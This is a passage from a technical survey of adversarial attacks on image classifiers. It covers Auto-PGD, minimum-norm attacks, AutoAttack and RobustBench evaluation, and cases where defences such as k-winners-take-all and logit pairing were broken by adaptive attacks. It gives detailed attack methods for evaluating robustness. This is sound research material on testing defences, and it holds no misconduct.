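Auto-PGD, from the same paper by Croce and Hein, chooses the step size while it runs, so the user sets only the number of steps. Each step begins like a PGD step, but the program then combines the proposed move with the previous one, weighted three to one, and projects the result again. This momentum keeps the image from jumping back and forth while the steps are large.

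The first step size is 2ε, enough to carry a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other. At fixed checkpoints, the program decides whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The program halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

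After halving the step size, the program returns to the image with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8, the step size starts at 16 and would end at 0.0625 if every checkpoint halved it. The attack explores the whole allowed region early on, then gradually narrows its search around the best point. The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so the first one in a run of 1,000 steps comes after step 220. The loss rises more slowly in such a run but ends higher.

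Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. The table shows average robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack. The PGD row shows the version that was most often the strongest of the six.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

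Changing the loss made more difference than changing the step-size rule. The margin loss was almost as good as DLR on average, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat all six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models. Most of the others had masked gradients, and on those a constant, very large step worked better.

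### Searching for the smallest change

All the attacks so far take the budget as given and look for an error within it. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to: the model misclassifies x + δ, and x + δ is a valid image

In the linear example, a perfect minimum-norm attack would return 0.143 for the ℓ∞ norm, so the classifier withstands a budget of 0.1 and fails at 0.15. After running a minimum-norm attack once on every test image, a researcher can find the robust accuracy at any budget by counting the images whose smallest change exceeds it. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each budget, and Dong and colleagues used a binary search to find the smallest budget at which such attacks succeed. For a neural network, a minimum-norm attack may not find the smallest possible change, so its result is again an upper bound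 on robustness.

Finding the smallest change that makes a model misclassify an image is harder than finding one within a fixed budget. A program can easily shrink a change that is too large, but no similarly simple step makes the model misclassify an image. Carlini and Wagner's attack, like the original one by Szegedy and colleagues, therefore minimises the size of the change plus a constant C times a penalty for correct classification. If C is too small, the image is still classified correctly, and if C is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) report in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best C for different MNIST images ranged from 1/2,048 to 32. The attack has to search for C separately for each image, running up to 10,000 iterations for each value it tries.

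**DDN.** Rony and colleagues' attack for the ℓ2 norm has no such constant. In each iteration, the program takes a step along the gradient and then rescales the whole change to a set length. If the current image is adversarial, the program makes the length 5% smaller for the next iteration, and otherwise 5% larger. One decrease and one increase together multiply the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the length still shrinks slightly when the attack goes back and forth across the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. The program also rounds the pixel values to 256 levels in every iteration, so the result still works when saved as an ordinary image file.

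On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed about 36,000 gradients per image and found changes with an average ℓ2 length of 0.154. DDN needed 100 gradients and found slightly smaller changes, averaging 0.150. On MNIST, DDN's changes were 4% larger than Carlini and Wagner's after 100 gradients and 2% larger after 1,000.

**FAB.** Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, apply the formula from the linear example over and over. At the current image, the program estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class l:

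distance = |z_l − z_y| / ‖∇ₓz_l − ∇ₓz_y‖_q

where q stands for the dual norm. This is the score divided by the size of the weights, with the gap between two logits as the score. The program picks the nearest boundary and treats it as flat. It finds the closest valid point on that boundary to the current image and the closest one to the original image, and moves to a weighted average of the two, going slightly too far so as to cross over. Including the original image keeps the search from drifting away. Whenever the model misclassifies the result, the program records the change and goes 10% of the way back towards the original before continuing. At the end, it searches the line between its best adversarial example and the original for an even closer one.

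FAB has no step size, and rescaling the logits does not affect it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, with 100 restarts each, FAB and PGD performed similarly in the ℓ∞ norm, leaving average robust accuracies of 45.5% and 46.1% over several budgets. FAB was far stronger in ℓ2 (35.6% against 44.9%) and ℓ1 (29.5% against 49.5%). On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly better in ℓ∞ and ℓ2. FAB needs a separate gradient for every class, which is impractical with 1,000 classes. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein therefore use a version that considers one wrong class at a time.

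The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image that is quite different from the original and that the model already puts in another class. A binary search between the two images finds a point on the decision boundary, and the attack then follows the boundary towards the original. The gradient is most likely to be informative near the boundary, even if it is useless around the original image.

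**FMN.** DDN works only for the ℓ2 norm, because forcing a change to an exact length interferes with the search in other norms, especially those that favour changing few values. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ by treating the length as a limit, so the program shrinks the change only if it exceeds that limit. For ℓ0, the limit is the number of values that may change, and the program keeps the largest changes and cancels the rest.

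Until the attack first succeeds, FMN sets the limit to the current size of the change plus the distance to the boundary, estimated with the same formula as FAB. In the linear example, the first estimate would be exactly 0.143. After the first success, FMN lowers the limit each time the attack succeeds and raises it each time the attack fails, by percentages that shrink over the run. *HO-FMN* (2024), a follow-up on tuning the attack's settings, starts with no limit so that the attack can explore freely at first.

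**APGD-min**, from *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), combines FMN's moving limit with Auto-PGD. Scionis and colleagues built it because Auto-PGD was among the best attacks for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ but could test only one budget at a time. The first limit again comes from the estimated distance to the boundary. After a success, the program lowers the limit towards the size of the smallest adversarial change so far, and after a failure it raises the limit. The step size changes in proportion to the limit. The program keeps Auto-PGD's checkpoints but returns to the best adversarial example instead of the point with the highest loss. Scionis and colleagues use APGD-min as one of a larger group of attacks.

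### What the attacks cost

The number of iterations is a poor measure of how much computation an attack needs, because some attacks do more per iteration than others. A PGD or Auto-PGD iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, while a FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The table gives approximate totals for one image, using settings from the papers above.

| Attack | Setting | Passes |
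|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 step | 2 |
| PGD | 20 steps, 1 run | 40 |
| Auto-PGD | 100 steps, 1 run | 200 |
| DDN | 100 to 1,000 steps | 200 to 2,000 |
| FMN or APGD-min | 500 steps, 1 run | 1,000 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 100 steps, 9 classes | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 100 iterations, 9 classes | 2,700 |
| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10, full search for C | 72,000 |

Rony and colleagues timed attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs using a single 2017 graphics card. DDN with 100 steps took about ten minutes, and Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than 35 hours.

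### Why adversarial training leaves the gradients useful

Adversarial training aims to lower the highest loss within the budget, not to deny an attacker useful gradients. The training program follows gradients to find inputs with a high loss, so it would lose its own source of examples if the gradients stopped pointing towards such inputs.

When a model is trained with one-step attacks such as FGSM, the training loss sometimes falls because the attack has become weaker. Rony and colleagues describe how the model can settle into a state where its gradients lead only to easy examples. Training with several PGD steps from random starting points makes this much harder.

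One way to check is to compare gradient attacks with Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and looks only at the model's outputs. If the gradients are informative, an attack that uses them should find more errors. Croce and Hein (2020) tested several released checkpoints with both kinds:

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack |
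|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al., CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% |
| *robustness* library, CIFAR-10 | 51.72% | 49.32% | 49.81% | 58.12% |
| Carmon et al., CIFAR-10 | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% |
| Mądry et al., MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% |

On the CIFAR-10 models, the three gradient attacks work quite differently, but their results are within about 2.5 points of each other, and all of them clearly beat random search. On the MNIST model, random search found more errors than any of the gradient attacks, so that model's gradients are less reliable, though random search beat Auto-PGD by only two points.

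For a soundly trained model, the attacker solves the same inner problem that the training program solved, with two advantages. The weights no longer change, and the attacker can use far more computation on each image. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per CIFAR-10 image in each round of training, while nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD take 900 steps in total. The network in their paper had a robust accuracy of 50.0% against seven steps, and the released checkpoint has 44.28% against the 900. The two figures may come from separate training runs, but they suggest that the short attack used in training missed adversarial examples for about 6% of test images.

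## How robustness is measured and how tight the measurement is

Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the measured robust accuracy of a leading image classifier is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, which is unknown.

For a few models, a proof limits how far the measured robustness can exceed the true value. Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST network trained to be provably robust. Under attack, it still classified 93.96% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the proof guarantees 93.32%, so only 64 images are in doubt. The large CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models have no useful lower bound, so the practical way to judge how tight their figures are is to run a stronger attack and see how far the figures fall.

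### AutoAttack step by step

Developers used to choose the attack settings when they tested their own models, and they often chose badly. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a test with nothing to adjust. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

| Order | Attack | Setting | Passes for an image that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 100 steps, 1 run | 200 |
| 2 | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 100 steps towards each of 9 classes | 1,800 |
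| 3 | FAB, targeted | 100 iterations towards each of 9 classes | 2,700 |
| 4 | Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The attacks target the nine wrong classes that the model scores highest on the unaltered image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the attacks never target the other 990.

Each attack runs only on the images that no earlier attack has succeeded on, and an image counts as an error if any attack succeeds. The CIFAR-10 checkpoint by Mądry et al. classifies 8,714 test images correctly before any attack. After the first attack, 4,475 of these are still classified correctly. The other three attacks together find adversarial examples for only 71 more, which gives the published robust accuracy of 44.04%.

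On other models the later attacks matter far more. Croce and Hein compared each of four attacks with the best of the four on each of 49 models. At most, the cross-entropy attack left robust accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for targeted Auto-PGD. No single attack was reliable on its own, but at least one worked well on every model.

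An image that survives every attack requires 9,700 passes through the network, so robust models take the longest to test. One WideResNet-28-10 with a robust accuracy of 62.8% took 11.8 hours to test on a single graphics card. Croce and colleagues repeated that test with four random seeds, and the results had a standard deviation of 0.016 points, equivalent to one or two images. The test is therefore repeatable, but all four runs could have missed the same adversarial examples.

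For 48 of the 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 of them it was more than ten points lower. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the one its developers had obtained using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein nevertheless recommended AutoAttack only as a "minimal test" for new defences.

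Some papers use the name AutoAttack for a weaker procedure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and it reports robust accuracy about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard does. A difference that size can change a model's rank, since eight models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard lie within half a point of one another at around 57%.

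### The leaderboard's rules and its two columns

The three kinds of model that RobustBench excludes cause different problems for a fixed set of attacks:

- **Models without useful gradients.** Some models round the pixel values first, so a tiny change has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. An attacker must then work without gradients, which is less effective, or replace the rounding with a smooth approximation chosen for that model.
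- **Models with random behaviour.** The same image can get different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. The gradients are also noisy. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step to attack such models, but averaging does not always suffice.
- **Models that run an optimisation loop for each image.** Computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or extremely expensive, and attackers usually have to design a loss by hand.

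Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules could discourage research on such designs. They plan to relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test.

A model can satisfy all three rules and still look more robust than it is. One sign of this is that a black-box attack beats white-box attacks. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the three gradient attacks' result, and the leaderboard marks the result as potentially unreliable. Croce and colleagues added the warning after Square Attack lowered one model's robust accuracy by more than ten extra points, to 18.50%. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered the model's robust accuracy to 7.40%.

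On the RobustBench list of 2 April 2026, AutoAttack's result differed from the lowest known robust accuracy for 16 of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models. Eleven of these were ordinary adversarially trained networks, with gaps of 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points. The other five contained an unusual component or combined several networks, and their gaps ranged from 0.37 to 11.10 points. The reliability warning flagged the models with the two largest gaps, but it did not flag two models with the MeanSparse component, whose robust accuracy fell by 2.2 and 3.1 points under adapted attacks.

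Where the two columns agree, the figure is not necessarily tight. It may be that nobody has submitted a better attack.

### What stronger attacks still find

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, looked for better starting points for attacks. Tashiro and colleagues had earlier picked a random direction in the space of the model's outputs and started from an image altered to move the outputs that way. Liu and colleagues noticed that, for any given model, successful starts tended to share a direction. Their program records which directions worked in the first round and favours them afterwards. It also drops the images with the lowest loss, which are the least likely to yield an adversarial example, and uses the saved steps on the rest.

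The attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every one of the nearly 50 models tested, using about a tenth of the forward passes. The average reduction was only 0.1 percentage points. The Carmon checkpoint's robust accuracy fell from 59.53% to 59.42%, a difference of 11 images. The largest difference was 0.46 points, on a model that AutoAttack had already reduced to 1.35%.

A new loss function produced gains of a similar size. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) defined the loss as the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. They combined an attack using this loss with targeted Auto-PGD and tested 29 of the highest-ranked models. The combination lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack did, in a quarter of the time.

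Xie and colleagues then ran 17 attacks on ten leading CIFAR-10 models and counted an image as robust only if the model classified it correctly under every attack. For nine of the models, robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. The last eight attacks together accounted for at most 0.05 points of the drop on those nine, so more attacks of this type seem unlikely to lower robust accuracy much further. However, the attacks are closely related and may all miss the same adversarial examples.

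The tenth model mixes the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. Its robust accuracy fell 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%, and it dropped from third place to fifth among the ten. In April 2026 the leaderboard still listed its robust accuracy as 68.06% in both columns.

Even simple attacks can come close to AutoAttack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that plain PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1% of the leaderboard's figure on ImageNet. Measurements by Xie and colleagues suggest that this depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, 100 steps of PGD gave a robust accuracy 2.0 to 3.6 points above AutoAttack's for ten of their 11 ImageNet models, and more than nine points above it for the eleventh, another mixture of classifiers. With their own loss, the difference was within one point for all 11.

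The gaps are much larger when the attack can adapt to the defence. The program in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) searches for an attack that suits each defence, within a time limit per image. Against 14 of the 24 defences tested, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack and typically twice as fast. Against the other ten, they found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. Some of the 24 defences included a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so these results are weaker evidence about plain adversarial training.

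### Robustness curves

Each figure so far describes a model at a single budget. A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every budget, starting with clean accuracy at a budget of zero and falling as the budget grows. A minimum-norm attack can produce the whole curve in one run.

Suppose two models classify the same five images correctly, and the table gives the smallest ℓ∞ change, in steps out of 255, that fools each model:

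| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Model B | 3 | 5 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 11.2 |
| Larger of the two | 7 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 12.8 |

At the standard budget of 8, model A classifies four images correctly under the attack and model B classifies three. At a budget of 11, model A fails on every image while model B still classifies three correctly, so the models' ranking depends on the budget.

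The area under a robustness curve equals the average smallest change, counting any image the model misclassifies from the start as zero. Scionis and colleagues use this area to rank models without choosing a budget. They divide it by the area for a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. In the example, model A scores 9.4 / 12.8 = 73% and model B scores 11.2 / 12.8 = 88%, so B ranks first despite doing worse at the standard budget.

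The evaluation covered 30 released models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, with 1,000 test images each. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while two others had 67.8%. But over the whole ℓ∞ curve, the first model scored higher, at 87.7% compared with just under 84% for the other two.

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack at ten different budgets. In the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget changed. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Some movement is inevitable because the ranking at a budget of zero is by clean accuracy, and making a model robust often lowers its clean accuracy.

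For checking a claim about 8/255, robust accuracy at 8/255 is a better measure than the area. The area also counts resistance to changes far larger than the developers claimed the model could resist, and a few very robust images can raise it considerably.

### How close attacks come to the best known result

Robustness curves also make it possible to compare attacks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran many attacks on the same model and kept the smallest change that any of them found for each image. Scionis and colleagues call the resulting curve the attack frontier. An attack's "optimality" measures how close its own curve comes to the frontier:

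optimality = (c × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (c × ε₀ − area under the frontier)

Here c is the model's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. For model A in the example, c is 1, ε₀ is 11 and the area under the frontier is 9.4. If an attack finds the smallest change on every image except the third, where it finds a change of 10.8 instead of 10, the area under its curve is 9.56. The attack's optimality is then (11 − 9.56) / (11 − 9.4) = 90%.

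*AttackBench* tests 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine models, with at most 2,000 passes per image. Targeted Auto-PGD did best in the ℓ∞ norm, with an average optimality of 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. No attack reached 100% in any norm, which is a reason to combine several attacks.

The same attack sometimes gave very different results in different software libraries. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ1 norm, the original Auto-PGD code had an optimality of 90.9%, while the ART library's version had about 26%. ART restarts the attack five times by default instead of once, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. A paper that names its attack but not the code it used may therefore omit a detail that affects its results.

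#### A larger ensemble against AutoAttack

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the frontier to build new combinations of attacks and compare them with AutoAttack. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including the version of Auto-PGD described earlier, with random restarts and targeted runs as extra options. They used 17 of the 30 models to choose the combinations and held out the other 13 for testing.

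A program builds each ensemble by starting with no attacks and repeatedly giving more passes to the attack that raises average optimality most per extra pass. It stops at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. In the largest ℓ∞ ensemble, variants of Auto-PGD received 7,500 of the 12,000 passes. Average optimality on the held-out models was within 0.4 percentage points of that on the 17 models used to choose the ensembles, so the ensembles had not overfitted to those 17.

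The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the held-out models, at one standard budget for each norm.

| Norm | Models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Mean difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points in AutoAttack's favour |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points in the ensemble's favour |
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points in the ensemble's favour |

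With only 1,000 images, a robust accuracy of around 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The comparison between the two methods is more precise because both attacked the same images.

Four of the five ℓ∞ results are ties, including one on a model that both methods reduced to 0.0%, and the only win was by 0.2 points. AutoAttack's largest advantage was 0.9 points, on an ImageNet model from the *robustness* library. AutoAttack used at most about 6,700 passes per image on average for these models, so the ensemble failed to beat it despite using nearly twice the computation or more. This is good evidence that AutoAttack's ℓ∞ figures are tight for adversarially trained models.

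The ensemble does better when the comparison covers the whole ℓ∞ curve, which its designers optimised it for. Its optimality there matched or exceeded AutoAttack's on ten of the 13 models. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, which may make AutoAttack look slightly weaker or stronger than it is.

The ℓ2 results look much worse for AutoAttack. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 20.3%. The ensemble reduced this to 15.5%, so almost a quarter of the images that had survived AutoAttack were not robust.

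However, none of the 13 held-out models was trained against ℓ2 changes. The five models in the collection that were, including one also trained against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes, are all among the 17 used to choose the ensembles. On those five, the two methods agree to within 0.1 points in ℓ2. AutoAttack's ℓ2 figures therefore seem tight for models trained in that norm and looser for others. Croce and Hein originally tested AutoAttack in ℓ2 on six models, all trained for ℓ2 robustness. For the one model trained only against ℓ1 changes, the ensemble reduced ℓ1 robust accuracy from 52.0% to 51.7%.

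Scionis and colleagues suggest using the smaller ensembles to reject weak models early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, further passes with the same ensemble cannot reverse the order. A different attack could reverse it, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound on its robustness.

The frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool. In ℓ∞, the largest ensemble had an average optimality of 99.57% on the held-out models, so it nearly matched the best result of the whole pool, but the true smallest changes could be smaller than any the pool found. The pool contains only white-box, gradient-based attacks, so a model with masked gradients could appear robust to all of them. AutoAttack includes the black-box Square Attack for such cases, so it is the safer choice for an unfamiliar defence.

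## Claims that collapsed under new attacks and claims that held

Researchers have tested most early robustness claims for released CIFAR-10 models with several rounds of stronger attacks, and the results have been very uneven. For each of nine models, the table gives three robust accuracy figures in order: the one its developers originally reported, as collected by Croce and Hein; the one under a single attack, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss; and the one RobustBench lists now.

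| Model | Clean accuracy | Originally reported | Cross-entropy attack alone | Listed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al. | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.08% |
| Carmon et al. | 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 56.64% | 34.22% |
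| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 59.09% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 18.50%, then 7.40% |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 0.28% |

The first three models each lost about three percentage points of accuracy, or some 300 of the 10,000 test images, and their claims largely held. (TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with a different training loss.) The other six lost between 23 and 45 points. The later attacks stayed within the developers' own norm and budget, so these results directly contradict the claims. Four of the six models still have some robustness, since the same attacks reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. The last two have little or no robustness.

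In the failed cases, the original attack missed adversarial examples that existed. Sometimes the attack was too weak. One ordinary 100-step attack lowered the "restricted hidden space" model's robust accuracy from 32.32% to 8.16%. More often the cause was gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust.

### When the loss hides the errors

Feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training both change how adversarial examples are generated during training. For these two models, and for adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial learning, the attack that uses cross-entropy loss gives a result within four points of the original claim. A developer who tested only with that loss would have had no reason to doubt the claim.

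Losses other than cross-entropy lowered the feature scattering model's robust accuracy much further. One run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left it at 64.42%. Five runs with the DLR loss, which ignores the scale of the logits, left it at 48.96%, and nine runs aimed at particular wrong classes left it at 37.29%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy by over five points more than the cross-entropy attack did.

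In the extreme form of this problem, the loss saturates and its gradient is almost entirely zero, as in the model by Atzmon and colleagues. The cross-entropy attack still fools the feature scattering model on more than a quarter of the images it initially gets right, so that model's gradient has not vanished as completely. Part of the explanation may be that, as *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* describes, training against cross-entropy attacks can make a model resistant to attacks that use that loss but leave it open to attacks that use others.

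The lower figure for feature scattering looks stable. The same paper's program searched for an attack suited to this model, and the attack it found left accuracy at 37.11%, slightly higher than AutoAttack did.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Some defenses that mask gradients fail when an attack runs longer. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed a training method for ImageNet and reported the highest accuracy at the time under both white-box and black-box attacks. They released trained ImageNet models with their code.

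The method minimises

L(θ, x, y) + λ · D( f(θ, x), f(θ, x + δ*) )

where δ* is the change found by the training attack, f gives the model's logits, D measures the distance between two sets of logits, and λ sets how much that distance counts. The second term pushes the model to produce similar logits for an image and its attacked version.

The claim covered ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255, four times the limit on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard. The attacker had to make the model output one randomly chosen wrong class. Against this attack, Kannan et al. reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for the training method of Mądry et al.

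Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released model in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They first raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the developers' own evaluation code, changing nothing else, and accuracy fell significantly. They then ran their own implementation of PGD until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. This targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model output the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of the images. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

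To see why 20 steps had not been enough, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images. Near some of the images, the defended model's loss was lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's. The training made PGD take more steps in these regions but did not stop it. At a budget of 16/255, accuracy fell to roughly 0% for both the defended model and an ordinarily trained one.

Engstrom and colleagues also noted two ways the new method departs from the objective of Mądry et al. It trains partly on clean images, while the original objective uses only attacked ones. Its training attack also pushes images toward a particular wrong class instead of maximizing the loss. They did not test how much either change contributed to the failure.

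The developers accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the figures in the original paper came from different, unreleased models. The attack therefore refutes any claim that the released checkpoint is robust, but outsiders could not attack the models behind the 27.9% figure.

### k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all defense was designed to mask gradients. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest values, for example the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are the largest, so the model's output jumps.

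*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) plotted these jumps. As the input changed by at most 0.1% of its range, the model's output stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, stayed there, and jumped again. The gradient is correct on each flat stretch but contains no information about the next jump.

The developers had tested the model with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples computed on a separately trained copy, but not with a black-box attack that queries the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

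Their next attack measured the slope over a much wider area. At each step, they made 20,000 copies of the image, added random noise to each with a standard deviation equal to the budget of 8/255, and averaged the results so that the jumps largely cancelled out. Over 100 steps, that came to about two million copies per image. The developers had reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this design, and the new attack reduced it to 0.16%. Accuracy for a version without adversarial training fell from 13.1% to zero.

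The 18.50% and 7.40% on RobustBench are for a different network with the same design, the one that prompted the leaderboard's reliability warning. Ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18s on the same list reach up to 52.48% robust accuracy without extra images. The jagged design therefore seems to remove most of the robustness that adversarial training would otherwise provide.

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks*, one adversarially trained model held up until the attacks were given more time. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, it kept 64.91% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.56% under the attacks found by the search program, with the usual limit of three seconds per image for each attack. When the limit was raised to 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.70%.

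### Components added to a robust model

Other developers add a component to a good adversarially trained checkpoint. If gradients cannot pass through that component, an attack may fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

The standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forwards but replaces the problem component with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Suppose a component rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 10, and the next layer doubles the result. Inputs of 52 and 53 both give 100, so the gradient is zero. If the attacker treats the rounding as if it left its input unchanged, the gradient becomes 2. This correctly shows that a larger input will raise the output, which jumps to 120 once the input passes 55.

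An attack works better when the substitute it uses suits the component being replaced. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks* compares several substitutes for a defence called thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel value into a series of ones and zeros. An attack that treated the encoding as if it did nothing left the model with 18.5% accuracy, while one that replaced it with a small network trained to imitate it reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

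AutoAttack can miss such problems. The table compares four modified models with the checkpoints they came from. The adapted attacks in the last column account for the added component.

| Component added | Original checkpoint | With component, AutoAttack | With component, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-ODE layer | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the Bartoldson model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
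| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| JPEG compression and distorted output probabilities | 60.04% | 60.72% | 60.04% |

Under AutoAttack, each component seemed to add between 0.7 and 4.7 points. The adapted attacks removed the whole gain, and the first three models scored below the checkpoints they started from.

A neural-ODE layer computes its output by solving a differential equation. To bypass this layer, the attackers ran Auto-PGD on the original checkpoint, which lacks it, and tried the resulting images on the modified model. The two models share most of their weights, so many of the images fooled both. Tramèr and colleagues note in discussing k-winners-take-all that adversarial examples from a separately trained network are usually much less effective.

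MeanSparse replaces values inside the network with their average if they are already close to it, which blocks small changes and their gradients. Auto-PGD with BPDA produced the lower figures.

A component can mask gradients without doing anything else. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined takes the exponential of its outputs and then the logarithm. Mathematically, this returns the original numbers, but on a computer it makes the gradients unstable, and removing the step broke the defence.

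### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. In 2017, almost no paper proposing a defence tested it against adaptive attacks. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were therefore sound, Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one.

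Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without working out what kind of attack their own required. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, guessed which part of the defence mattered most, and aimed a simple attack at it. They contacted all the developers, and every group agreed that the attacks worked except one, which never replied.

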